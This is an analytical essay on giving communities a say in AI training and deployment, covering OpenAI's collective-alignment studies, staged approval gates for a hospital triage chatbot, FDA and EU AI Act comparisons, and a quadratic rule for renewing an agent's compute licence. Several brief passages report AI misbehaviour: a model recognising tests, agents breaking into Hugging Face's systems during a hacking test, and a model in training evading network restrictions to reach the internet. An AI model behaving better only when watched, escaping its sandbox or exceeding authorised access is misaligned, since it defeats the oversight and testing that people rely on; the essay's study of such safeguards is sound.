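OpenAI first funded outside experiments in collecting public views through a grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI. The programme did not commit the company to following those views. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published in February 2025, OpenAI said it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted to consider much broader public input in future.

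In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants judged specific cases, and OpenAI worked out rules from their answers. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, participants wrote general rules, and how those rules applied in a specific case depended on the model. Specific cases are easier to judge than general rules, and they expose disagreements that a word like "respectful" can hide. But the developer gains influence by choosing the cases, and must decide which general rule a set of judgements supports.

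About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

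The 80 per cent figure is an average across rankings, so it does not show how many rules people disputed. It may also overstate their agreement with the Model Spec. The rules leave a lot open to interpretation, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model doing the ranking had already learned from data on human preferences. Where the rules were vague, the model may have ranked answers by what people usually like, which would produce agreement whatever was in the rules.

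OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted a change and tested whether the new wording brought the automated ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the change, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported it. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version had missed. But no researcher could read the responses of millions of people, so a larger exercise would have to rely more on the automated version.

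OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions and were less likely to accept changes to the rules that rank highest in the Model Spec. Nobody went back to the participants to ask whether the proposals reflected what they meant. Two secondary accounts, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe what happened to three of the proposals:

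- OpenAI adopted a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns.
- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, which many participants had favoured, because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale.
- It deferred a change to allow erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants had supported, until it had done more work on safeguards.

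The refusal is defensible because participants judged each prompt on its own, and a persuasive message that looks harmless in a single conversation could be dangerous if a campaign sent a different version to each of ten million voters. But OpenAI could have explained this risk to the participants and asked them again. The refusal would have had public support if they had changed their minds; otherwise, the company would have had to overrule an informed opinion and say so.

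*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that OpenAI published in January 2026, shows how minority views can disappear when researchers summarise them. It used criteria from the same study for what a good answer to each prompt should do or avoid. Participants had rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts. The researchers published this full set and a shorter one, which usually kept the four most highly rated criteria for each prompt that did not conflict.

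One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full set included criteria for adding relevant Islamic context, leaving out religious commentary, and pointing out patriarchal power and possible drawbacks for women. The short set did not mention religion, and it reduced the criticism of patriarchy to mentioning the effects on gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short set often reflects the participants' dominant views.

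The scoring formula for the full set also gives higher scores to criteria that more people rated, because it multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average rated by a single person. The researchers did not show a participant's own criterion to anyone else, so no one else could support it, even if it was a good idea that OpenAI had not thought of.

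To check the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Answers that scored higher won a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons, and the short set of criteria predicted the crowd's overall ranking about as well as the full set. The short set may still have lost something important, because a test of how well criteria predict most people's choices will hardly register the loss of a criterion that mattered to a small group.

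Hitzig and colleagues present the criteria as the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and as a tool for finding where models differ from what people want. They used the criteria to score five versions of GPT-5, which generally met two of the four criteria in the short sets. A community could use such a score to show that a model did not reflect its wishes, but OpenAI has not committed to improving the score.

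### Meta's forums and other exercises in 2026

Meta's Community Forums, developed with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, let participants discuss the issues, which neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's exercise did. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that the forums have expanded into an effort by several companies to ask people around the world how AI should be designed. The forums advise the companies, which make the final decisions. Rose, who worked at Meta when it set up the programme, is enthusiastic about it but does not name a decision that it changed.

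Rose also points to public assemblies on AI in Snohomish, Washington, and in Utah. These are meant to inform public policy, so officials would have to act on the results before the results could affect any model. This route to changing a chatbot's behavior is slower than a developer's survey, but it could lead to a law that the developer has to follow.

### Proof that it works, or cover for the company?

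Huang and colleagues regard their experiment as evidence that public input into training is feasible, and in a narrow sense they are right. A developer replaced half the ideas in its constitution with ideas from ordinary people and got a model that was about as capable and less biased. Companies will find it harder to argue that public rules would ruin their products. However, the experiment compared only one pair of models, and later systems do far more than answer questions.

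The participants also agreed more than one might expect. On an index where 0 means unanimity and 1 means an even split, the median statement scored 0.25. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation could overcome partisan divisions. That seems optimistic, because many of the statements were very general. Almost everyone wants a chatbot to be honest, but people might disagree about whether it should tell a claimant, without being asked, that she has been overpaid. The researchers note that people who share a principle may differ over how to apply it.

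Critics worry that these exercises make a company's decisions look like the public's, and OpenAI's own language gives them some reason to. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes mechanisms such as collective alignment as helping to "keep humanity in control" of AI, but a survey cannot do that while the company remains free to reject the results. OpenAI's researchers are more careful and list doubts about legitimacy among the limitations of their study. Huang and colleagues likewise avoid claiming that their participants spoke for the American public.

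The critics have the stronger argument about power. Neither OpenAI nor Huang and colleagues describe a case where the company adopted a rule from the public that it had opposed, which would be the clearest sign that participants had some control. But the exercises are still useful to people who want binding rights, because they produced working methods that a regulator or a steering body could require a developer to use. Both companies also released data from their studies, so outsiders can recalculate the results with a different cut-off or different groups.

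A company could answer much of the criticism by making a commitment before the vote. It could announce the question, the groups and the threshold, and promise to adopt every rule that passed unless it gave a reason from a list published in advance. A company that didn't want a permanent commitment could limit how long it lasted. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a decision might bind for two years, or until a model passes a particular test. The commitment would still need a contract or law to make it enforceable.

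### Which training decisions suit a community

Rose would let the public define values and priorities while experts handle the technical implementation. This is a reasonable starting point, but the boundary is hard to draw. In Anthropic's experiment, the cut-off, the grouping method and the choice of prompts all looked technical, but each affected whose views reached the model. A more useful test may be whether a different choice would change which people the model serves well. If it would, the community has a claim to a say in that choice, even if specialists have to explain the options.

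| Decision | Who could make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the model should do in a disputed case, and which rule wins when two conflict | The community | The answer depends on values and on experience of the consequences |
| Test cases and pass marks for each group | The community, with its own analyst | Members know which mistakes cause serious harm |
| Instructions for raters | The developer drafts them and the community approves them | Raters fill gaps in the instructions with their own assumptions |
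| How to group people, merge statements and set thresholds | Specialists set out the options and the community chooses before the vote | A small change can reverse the result |
| Prompts used in training | The developer, with some cases from the community | Training needs a great many prompts, but a rule has little effect if none of them involve it |
| Model size, number of training steps and similar settings | The developer | The choice takes technical skill, and members can judge the results instead |

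Communities should spend more time than they have so far deciding which rule takes priority when two conflict. Anthropic's participants voted on each principle separately, and OpenAI's judged answers without weighing one principle against another. Claimants at the benefits office might vote for the chatbot to be both quick and thorough, but a developer couldn't tell from those votes what to do when a thorough answer takes 20 questions. Members could settle this by comparing a short conversation in which the chatbot misses some entitlements with a long one in which it finds them all.

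Even the settings in the last row can affect a community. A developer might save money with a smaller model that works nearly as well in English but much worse in Somali. Members can prevent this without understanding model sizes by setting a pass mark for Somali that the developer's model has to meet.

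## Staged approval for high-risk deployments

A pass mark protects people only if a system that misses it stays out of use. Staged approval is a way to ensure this by making permission for each wider use depend on evidence from the previous one. The decision point between two stages is called a gate, and each gate has required evidence and a designated decision-maker.

Bao and colleagues want certification of high-risk systems to include staged field testing and long-term monitoring. They cite evidence that most models do much worse over several turns than in a single exchange, so a fixed list of test questions can miss faults that appear only as a conversation goes on. They don't set out the stages, so the table shows how five might work for the hospital's triage chatbot.

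| Stage | Evidence needed to enter it | Who opens the gate | What sends the chatbot back | Powers a community body could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on past and invented cases | A written statement of what the chatbot is for and who will use it | The hospital's safety staff | A failed pass mark, which returns it to the developer | Choosing test cases, and pass marks for each group |
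| Supervised trial, in which a nurse checks every ranking before it takes effect | Test results that meet every group's pass mark | An ethics committee and the steering body, which must both agree | More serious errors than the trial plan allows | A veto over the start, and a seat on the board that watches the results |
| Limited release at one site, with nurses checking a sample of rankings | Trial results for each group, and a comparison with nurses working alone | The hospital's board and the steering body | A serious injury, or a major new version of the model | A veto over release to any group with too little evidence |
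| Wide release at every site | Several months of results from the first site | A regulator and the steering body | A rise in errors for any group, or a use that nobody tested | Suspending the chatbot for one group during an investigation |
| Periodic renewal, perhaps every year | The year's errors, complaints and occasions when nurses overruled the chatbot | A regulator and the steering body | Missing evidence, which ends the permission | A vote on renewal |

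Expanding a deployment should require more agreement than stopping it. Two bodies have to agree before the chatbot reaches more patients, but a single nurse who sees it put a heart attack patient at the back of the queue should be able to switch it off at once. The two bodies can decide later whether to restart it, and at which stage.

A new version doesn't always have to repeat every stage. If the developer corrects the wording of one question, rerunning the offline tests may be enough, but a version with a new base model should go back to a supervised trial. Someone other than the developer has to decide how big the change is.

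In the supervised trial, a nurse checks every ranking, so the hospital learns how often the chatbot is wrong. But only a limited release can show what happens once busy nurses begin to trust the chatbot.

### What a trial can show

The chatbot may be unsafe even if nobody comes to serious harm in a trial. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the chance that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 patients and no serious harm, the hospital can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent, or one patient in 1,000.

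The trial provides much less evidence about a small community. If Tamil speakers make up 2 per cent of patients, the trial will include about 60 of them. If none of those 60 is seriously harmed, the upper bound on their rate of serious harm is 3/60, or 5 per cent, so the trial cannot rule out that the chatbot seriously harms almost one Tamil speaker in 20.

An overall limit could hide such harm, just as the average error rate hid the benefits chatbot's problem in Somali. If the triage chatbot seriously harmed 3 per cent of Tamil speakers and nobody else, the rate for all patients would be 0.06 per cent, which is within a limit of 0.1 per cent. A trial with 60 Tamil speakers would also have a 16 per cent chance (0.97⁶⁰) of showing no harm.

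The hospital should therefore decide how many people it needs from each group before setting the size of the whole trial. A trial that enrolled patients as they arrived would need 150,000 to include 3,000 Tamil speakers, which would take about four years at 100 patients a day. Recruiting 300 Tamil speakers specifically would lower the bound for that group to 1 per cent. Fifty hospitals that each recruited 60 Tamil speakers could pool their results and reach 0.1 per cent, provided they all used the same version in the same way. If none of this is practical, the hospital can go ahead for other patients and have a nurse continue to check every Tamil speaker's ranking.

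The pass mark should apply to an upper bound on the rate of serious harm in each group. A small sample raises that bound, so a developer could not pass by testing on very few people. But a rule that allows no serious harm among 3,000 patients will reject many good systems. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.02 per cent, a fifth of the limit, has a 45 per cent chance of harming at least one patient in the trial. Allowing one harmed patient among about 4,750 gives the same assurance about the limit and cuts the chance of rejecting this chatbot to 25 per cent. A steering body could reasonably choose either rule, depending on how badly patients need the chatbot.

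These figures assume that staff notice every harm and know what caused it. In an emergency department, some patients die even when the queue works well, and others fall ill after going home. For mistakes that also happen without the chatbot, the hospital needs a comparison group. If nurses working alone miss 2 per cent of urgent cases, a trial needs about 3,800 urgent patients with the chatbot and 3,800 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 3 per cent.

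### How medicines regulators use gates

The best-known model for staged approval is the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call it approval regulation, which combines compulsory testing with a veto. A company must test its drug before going further, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to let it proceed. The veto in turn makes companies follow the testing rules, because they cannot sell the drug without permission. They also have reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because much of their future profit depends on drugs it has yet to approve.

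Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test safety and benefit in patients, and a phase III trial typically has 300 to 3,000 participants. Even the largest of these could easily miss a harm that affects one patient in 2,000, so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval and often require further studies.

During a large drug trial, an independent data-monitoring board, made up mainly of doctors and statisticians, looks at results that the researchers cannot yet see. The board can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is harming people, if it is so clearly better that the comparison group should have it too, or if the trial can no longer produce a useful result. It uses strict thresholds for these early checks, because checking the data five times at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold raises the chance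 of a false positive to about 14 per cent. A triage trial could have a similar board with two patients on it. The patients would have to keep early results secret from the people they represent, which would be uncomfortable if the figures looked worrying but did not meet the threshold for stopping.

Patients also take part in the final approval stage. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) notes that patient representatives have a say in FDA approval. They sit on advisory committees, whose votes do not bind the agency. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys, after families had campaigned for it. A majority of the advisory committee had found the evidence of benefit inadequate. Anyone who gives a community a role in approval should expect it to sometimes want approval sooner than the experts do.

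The FDA's control is weakest after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further research. According to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a regulator has most power just before a product reaches the market, when the company most needs its consent. Doctors and insurers can still refuse to recommend or pay for an approved drug they think unhelpful. A hospital could protect its patients in the same way by declining to buy an approved chatbot.

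### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposes creating a federal agency and barring the sale of certain complex and dangerous algorithms without its approval. Developers would need to show that their algorithms were safe and effective for their intended use and that safeguards would prevent harmful misuse. The agency could attach conditions to its approval, such as limiting a self-driving system to highways. A regulator could likewise approve the triage chatbot for adults but not children, or only for the languages in which it had enough evidence.

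The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 20 experts, wants one approval gate for the base model and, in high-risk areas, another for each application. The developer would bear the burden of proof at each gate, and affected people could take part through panels or juries. The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether a new agency should exist, but it doubts that FDA-style testing can work for base models, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might cause. It thinks the approach suits applications much better. It also warns regulators to distinguish an AI system's users from its subjects. When a hospital buys a system, for example, patients suffer from its mistakes, so evidence that the hospital is satisfied would not be enough.

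Carpenter and Ezell explain why frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, fit the FDA's system badly. An approved drug remains the same molecule, while a developer can retrain a model and a hospital can change its behaviour by connecting it to other software. This weakens the evidence, because regulators can combine thousands of patients' experiences only if the patients all took the same thing. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA partly addresses this problem by letting manufacturers submit a plan of expected changes for approval in advance. Changes within the approved plan need no further permission. A hospital could also require a fixed version in its contract.

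Approval is also difficult because one base model can have many uses. A successful triage trial reveals little about how the same model would handle fraud checks at a bank. Drug testers know to look for side effects such as liver damage, which doctors have measured for decades, but advanced AI may cause some harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point out that financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

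Unlike a pill, a model may also behave better because it is being watched, so its good test results may not carry over to ordinary use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on the blog thezvi, includes extracts in which OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising that it was in a test than GPT-6 Astra had. Trials would give more reliable evidence if they looked like normal work and if the hospital compared their results with what happened after release.

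An AI model can do damage before anyone sells it, whereas a failed drug is usually harmless if it never reaches patients. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Requiring approval only at the point of sale would have been too late to prevent this. That risk is one reason some proposals require approval before large training runs.

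Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for frontier AI, and think better testing methods and experience with other rules could overcome some of its problems. Most of these problems are already much smaller for the triage chatbot, because it has one use, a known group of patients and an outcome that hospitals can measure. Community bodies would therefore do better to seek power over approval gates for applications like this one, and to leave tests for dangerous general capabilities mainly to specialists.

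### Company-run stages: GPT-6 Astra

AI companies already release some of their most powerful models in stages, but they make most of the approval decisions themselves. Two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This meant that, with the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had defined the level, decided that the model met it, and judged its own safeguards strong enough for release.

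The published evidence came mainly from offline tests. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving prohibited help with hacking, it refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

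On 3 September 2026 OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and said that paying customers and outside programmers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the limited release was meant to give businesses a chance to fix vulnerabilities. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it would also let OpenAI add computing capacity for a very large model. Most customers would get a version that refused advanced cybersecurity tasks, and a small group of testers would be the first to use Astra for that work.

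Restricting the most dangerous abilities to a few testers was a sensible use of stages. The check between the limited and general releases was much weaker, because OpenAI announced the general release before the limited one could have produced any evidence, and *Path to Astra* did not name a result that would stop the general release. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, the staggered release frustrated users, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised wider access soon. A company has strong commercial reasons to listen to its customers' complaints, but the people its model might harm usually do not know that a release decision is being made.

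Nevertheless, OpenAI has sometimes withheld approval. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. OpenAI also halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached the internet on 20 September, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. It later described a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These decisions delayed OpenAI in a close race with its competitors, so its staged approval is more than publicity.

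By November, OpenAI had set out a more formal system. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a model moving from research to use by OpenAI's own employees and then to public release, with a safety review required before each move. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, also argues for requiring structured safety documents before any large training run of a certain kind can continue. All these gates belong to OpenAI or the OpenAI Foundation.

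Four outside organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, can examine OpenAI's models and internal records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. ITPro describes their work as assessment and reporting, and mentions no power to block a release. The American government may have had more control over an earlier model. In June 2026, Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" for GPT-5.6, according to a report cited by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Officials, unlike a company, answer to voters, but this arrangement was informal and gave affected people no part in it.

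None of these accounts gives a say to people such as patients at a hospital whose computers Astra might be able to break into. OpenAI's leaders have since suggested that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses an agreed limit. They left open who would enforce the limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They also proposed basing the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist admits is hard to compare between companies.

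### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, whose duties are still coming into force, requires a public authority's approval for pre-market tests of certain high-risk systems on real people (Article 60). The Act's list of high-risk uses includes sorting emergency patients and deciding who qualifies for public benefits.

The company must send a testing plan to the national authority and wait for approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. A test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it explains why. Staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the company must fix the problem immediately, suspend the test until it has done so, or end the test.

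Participants must normally give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. This gives each affected person more control than users had over the release of Astra. But these are individual rights, and the Act does not let patients as a group refuse the trial, change its pass marks or see the results before the system goes on sale. Consent is also a weak protection in an emergency department, where someone with chest pain may agree to anything that seems likely to get them seen sooner.

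The next approval stage is less independent. For most uses on its high-risk list, the EU AI Act lets companies assess their own compliance before they sell a system. Some triage software would also need an outside check under the law on medical devices. A hospital that wanted its patients to have a vote would have to add that requirement itself.

### Delay, lost benefits and false assurance

Critics of gates argue that delay also harms people. If the chatbot would save one life a month by spotting urgent cases sooner, each month of testing leads to one more death. A steering body may overlook these deaths, because the families of people who died waiting will probably never know that a chatbot might have helped. But nobody knows before the trial whether the chatbot will save lives or cause deaths. Staged approval reduces the harm from waiting for evidence, since patients at the first site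 can benefit while the hospital gathers it. Each gate should also have a deadline, and the trial's monitoring board should be able to recommend early expansion if the results are very good.

Testing can also produce knowledge that would not otherwise exist. Amy Kapczynski, who advised the AI Now Institute's project, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. The AI Now Institute wants AI developers to be required to prove that their products are useful as well as safe. This would matter to the hospital because even a harmless chatbot wastes money if it sorts patients no better than nurses do.

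Another objection is that gates favour large companies, which can afford the tests. The AI Now Institute accepts that regulation has reduced competition between drug companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for small companies with fewer users, along with help to meet them. Fewer users mean less total harm, but a chatbot that sends a patient to the back of the queue harms that patient just as much if a start-up made it. Publicly funded shared tests would help small companies without lowering the standard, as would a limited release, which lets a company begin with one hospital.

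Some American critics also object on free speech grounds. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech looks like an unconstitutional restraint on publication, and favours voluntary testing and cooperation instead. This objection may be a serious legal obstacle to a national approval requirement for general-purpose models. It is much weaker against a public hospital deciding what to buy, since the developer can still offer its chatbot to everyone else.

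The hardest objection to answer is that gates give false assurance. Nurses may check an approved chatbot less carefully, and a hospital may use the approval as a defence when something goes wrong. That approval may rest on a trial with 60 people from the community the chatbot serves worst. Regulators can also grow too close to the companies they regulate. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants compulsory industry fees to help pay for an AI regulator. The AI Now Institute warns that a similar system has weakened the FDA, because the agency must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees. A tax paid into the general budget would give companies less leverage.

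Approval would mislead people less if it stated its limits. The hospital's notice could say that the trial had ruled out a rate of serious harm above 0.1 per cent for patients overall, but only above 5 per cent for Tamil speakers. An expiry date would also help, because a company that had not completed its promised studies would lose permission automatically. San Diego's yearly review of surveillance tools had this advantage, since the council had to vote again whether or not anyone had complained.

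### Local oversight as an alternative

A law could let each hospital or city supervise the systems it uses, rather than have a national regulator approve each stage of deployment. A local steering body might monitor a chatbot's results, hear complaints, and restrict or suspend the chatbot when something goes wrong. Hospitals could adopt useful tools quickly, and each community could set conditions that suited it. For example, a hospital with many elderly patients might require a nurse at the door.

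Tutt opposes a similar arrangement, in which American states would regulate algorithms separately. Tutt argues that companies would face a patchwork of standards, few states could attract enough experts, and special interests can capture state governments as easily as federal agencies. A single hospital would have even fewer experts. But Tutt's argument concerns rules for a whole market, and it is less persuasive against letting a hospital reject a product.

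Local bodies also hear about too few patients to estimate how often serious harm occurs. A steering body that hears about 60 Tamil-speaking patients may discover within a week that the chatbot misunderstands a common word for chest pain, which a national regulator might take months to notice. But it cannot tell from 60 patients whether serious harm affects one in 50 or one in 1,000. Finding that out would require many hospitals to report to the same place and count errors in the same way.

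Medical research has moved towards a combination of central and local review. Each American hospital in a large study once had its own ethics committee review the plan, which caused delays and contradictory demands. Federal rules now generally require one committee to review a federally funded study for all its American sites, but each hospital can still decline to take part. AI deployments could follow the same pattern. A national body would run the large trials and set minimum standards, and a local steering body could add conditions or refuse the system. Some hospitals would then turn down a good chatbot, and their patients would wait longer than people in the next town.

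## A formal rule for renewing or halting a deployment

A steering body that votes every year on whether to keep a system needs a way to weigh supporters against objectors. A headcount ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose, while counting money lets the richest person decide. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a formula that falls between the two, whose result determines how much computing power the system gets.

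The model covers one AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. It applies once the agent is in use, so it gives nobody a say over training. If the benefits office turned its chatbot into an agent that also decides simple claims, the people the agent affects would decide every three months whether to renew its computing budget.

### From contributions to a licence

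Only verified people can take part. They hold a governance currency, which is separate from the computing power the agent uses. The agent has none of this currency, so it cannot contribute to its own renewal. Chandra and colleagues do not specify how people would get the currency or whether everyone would start with the same amount.

People who want the agent to run contribute to an authorisation market, and people who want it stopped contribute to a halt market. If the agent doesn't run, all contributors get their currency back with a bonus, which is larger for those who contributed early. If it runs, both sides' contributions fund computing and oversight, so objectors help pay for an agent they opposed.

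Each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 each. The square root of 4 is 2, so they score (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)², or 100. One objector gives 36 and scores 6², or 36. The agent runs, although the supporters gave only 20 in total.

*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) introduced the formula for sponsors that add money to private donations. Donations alone raise too little for projects that benefit many people, because each donor considers only their own benefit. Under the formula, when someone who has given *c* donates a small extra amount, the project's funding rises by R/√*c* times that amount, where R is the sum of the square roots of all donations. So each person keeps giving until another pound of funding is worth √*c*/R of a pound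 to them. These fractions add up to 1 across all donors, so the project grows until another pound of funding brings a pound of benefit in total.

This result holds only if a sponsor pays the difference between the score and the donations, which would be 80 for the five supporters. Chandra and colleagues instead use the scores to compare two sides and set a computing budget, so the result does not apply to their rule.

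A new agent can start only if it meets three conditions:

- It is within certified safety limits. Otherwise it cannot run, however many people support it.
- The supporters' score reaches a participation floor, so that a handful of people cannot approve an agent that everyone else ignores.
- The supporters' score exceeds the objectors' score by at least the start margin.

An agent already running has to meet the same safety condition and floor, but its lead only has to reach a smaller halt margin. This keeps the agent from switching on and off whenever a few people change their minds.

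Suppose the floor is 80, the start margin is 50 and the halt margin is 20. In the paper's example, the agent has a lead of 64, so it starts. If another objector gives 4 at the next renewal, the objectors score (6 + 2)², or 64, and the lead drops to 36. That lead is too small to start a new agent but large enough to keep this one running. If yet another objector gives 1, the objectors score 81, the lead falls to 19 and the agent stops. The agent would also stop if one of its five supporters forgot to contribute, because the other four would score only 64, which is below the floor.

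Chandra and colleagues say the two margins favour safety because starting a deployment is harder than continuing one. But the lower margin also favours existing deployments. The deployer sets the floor and both margins in their timetable, so a steering body would need to control those numbers before the vote could have much effect.

A larger lead also earns an agent a larger budget, up to a safety ceiling that contributions cannot raise. If each point of the lead added 10 hours of running time and the ceiling was 500 hours, an agent with a lead of 64 would get 500 hours instead of 640. The budget is a signed compute licence, a digital permit that specifies the model, the amount of computing and the expiry date. The chip running the agent checks the signature and stops when the budget or the time runs out.

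### False identities and outvoted minorities

The table compares the paper's example with two others, using the same floor and start margin.

| Contributions | Total given for and against | Supporters' score | Objectors' score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five supporters give 4 each; one objector gives 36 | 20 and 36 | 100 | 36 | Runs |
| The same, but the objector splits the 36 among nine false identities | 20 and 36 | 100 | 324 | Does not run |
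| One hundred supporters give 1 each; five objectors give 36 each | 100 and 180 | 10,000 | 900 | Runs |

If the objector splits 36 equally among nine false identities, the nine contributions of 4 score (9 × 2)², or 324. In general, splitting a contribution equally among *n* identities multiplies its score by *n*. A supplier could do the same to keep its agent running.

In *Concave is the New Linear*, Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of this kind of attack by replaying 50 votes from five organisations that run blockchain projects, where people vote with digital tokens and can open as many accounts as they like. At Uniswap, one of the five, an attacker would have needed about $300 million on average to match the other voters if each token counted as one vote, but only about $75,000 with square-root voting and many accounts. The estimate assumes that nobody noticed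 the attack and turned out to oppose it.

Chandra and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every contributor is a verified person. That is more realistic for a benefits office, which has a list of claimants, than for an online service. But Bennett and colleagues warn that identity checks are not enough when attackers can buy real people's credentials. A supplier could also give nine genuine claimants 4 each to contribute on its behalf, and the score would again be 324. Buterin and colleagues call such collusion perhaps the greatest challenge for their formula.

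The example with 100 supporters is more troubling because nobody cheats. Suppose the agent saves each of the 100 a short wait, but wrongly stops the rent payments of five Somali speakers. If each supporter gives 1 and each of the five gives 36, the five still lose by 10,000 to 900. If we ignore the margins, they would have to give 400 each to tie, or 1,600 each if the number of supporters doubled. Equal shares of the currency would not solve this, since five people spending everything they had could still lose to a hundred spending very little.

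Supporters of quadratic rules usually recommend them to protect minorities. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) argues that quadratic voting answers the tyranny of the majority by giving proper weight to strong preferences. In quadratic voting, six votes cost 36 units, and in theory people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Someone who spends 36 units would therefore care six times as much as someone who spends 1. On that reading, the five claimants' losses total 30 and the supporters' gains total 100, so running the agent is better overall.

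Chandra and colleagues instead assume that people are willing to contribute up to roughly the full value of what they stand to gain or lose. If the contributions in this example equal those values, the losses total 180 and the gains total 100, yet the rule approves the agent even though it does more harm than good. They prove that this reversal can happen and present it as broad support overcoming concentrated wealth, but the formula cannot distinguish objectors who contribute a lot because they are rich from those who do so because they are desperate.

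Quadratic voting can sometimes help a minority. Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested a simplified version on 313 Californians and four proposed state laws. All four results matched those under majority voting. In 10,000 electorates simulated from the answers, a minority won at least one of the four votes about 30 per cent of the time. In about 31 per cent of those cases, the results were worse overall than under majority voting. The closest proposition had split the respondents 136 to 130, and a minority that size is much more likely to win than five people facing a hundred.

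One remedy that Bennett and colleagues suggest against false identities would also have protected the five claimants. Under it, a proposal must also pass a second vote that counts contributions one for one, which the supporters would have lost by 100 to 180. But this would let one rich objector block any proposal. A better safeguard would be to include a limit on serious errors for each language group in the certified safety condition, which overrides the vote. However, the model takes that condition as given, so a small group's best protection would depend on whoever writes it.

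The model also includes compensation, funded by a bond that the deployer loses if a review finds that the agent caused harm. Only harmed people who contributed to the halt market are compensated, so a claimant who did not foresee the harm gets nothing. Cautious claimants might therefore make tiny contributions to the halt market as insurance. If 100 of them gave 0.01 each, their combined score would be 100, the same as that of the five supporters who gave 4 each. Chandra and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no review will find harm to anyone who benefits from the agent overall, but real claimants may not know in advance whether they will benefit.

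### What the theory proves

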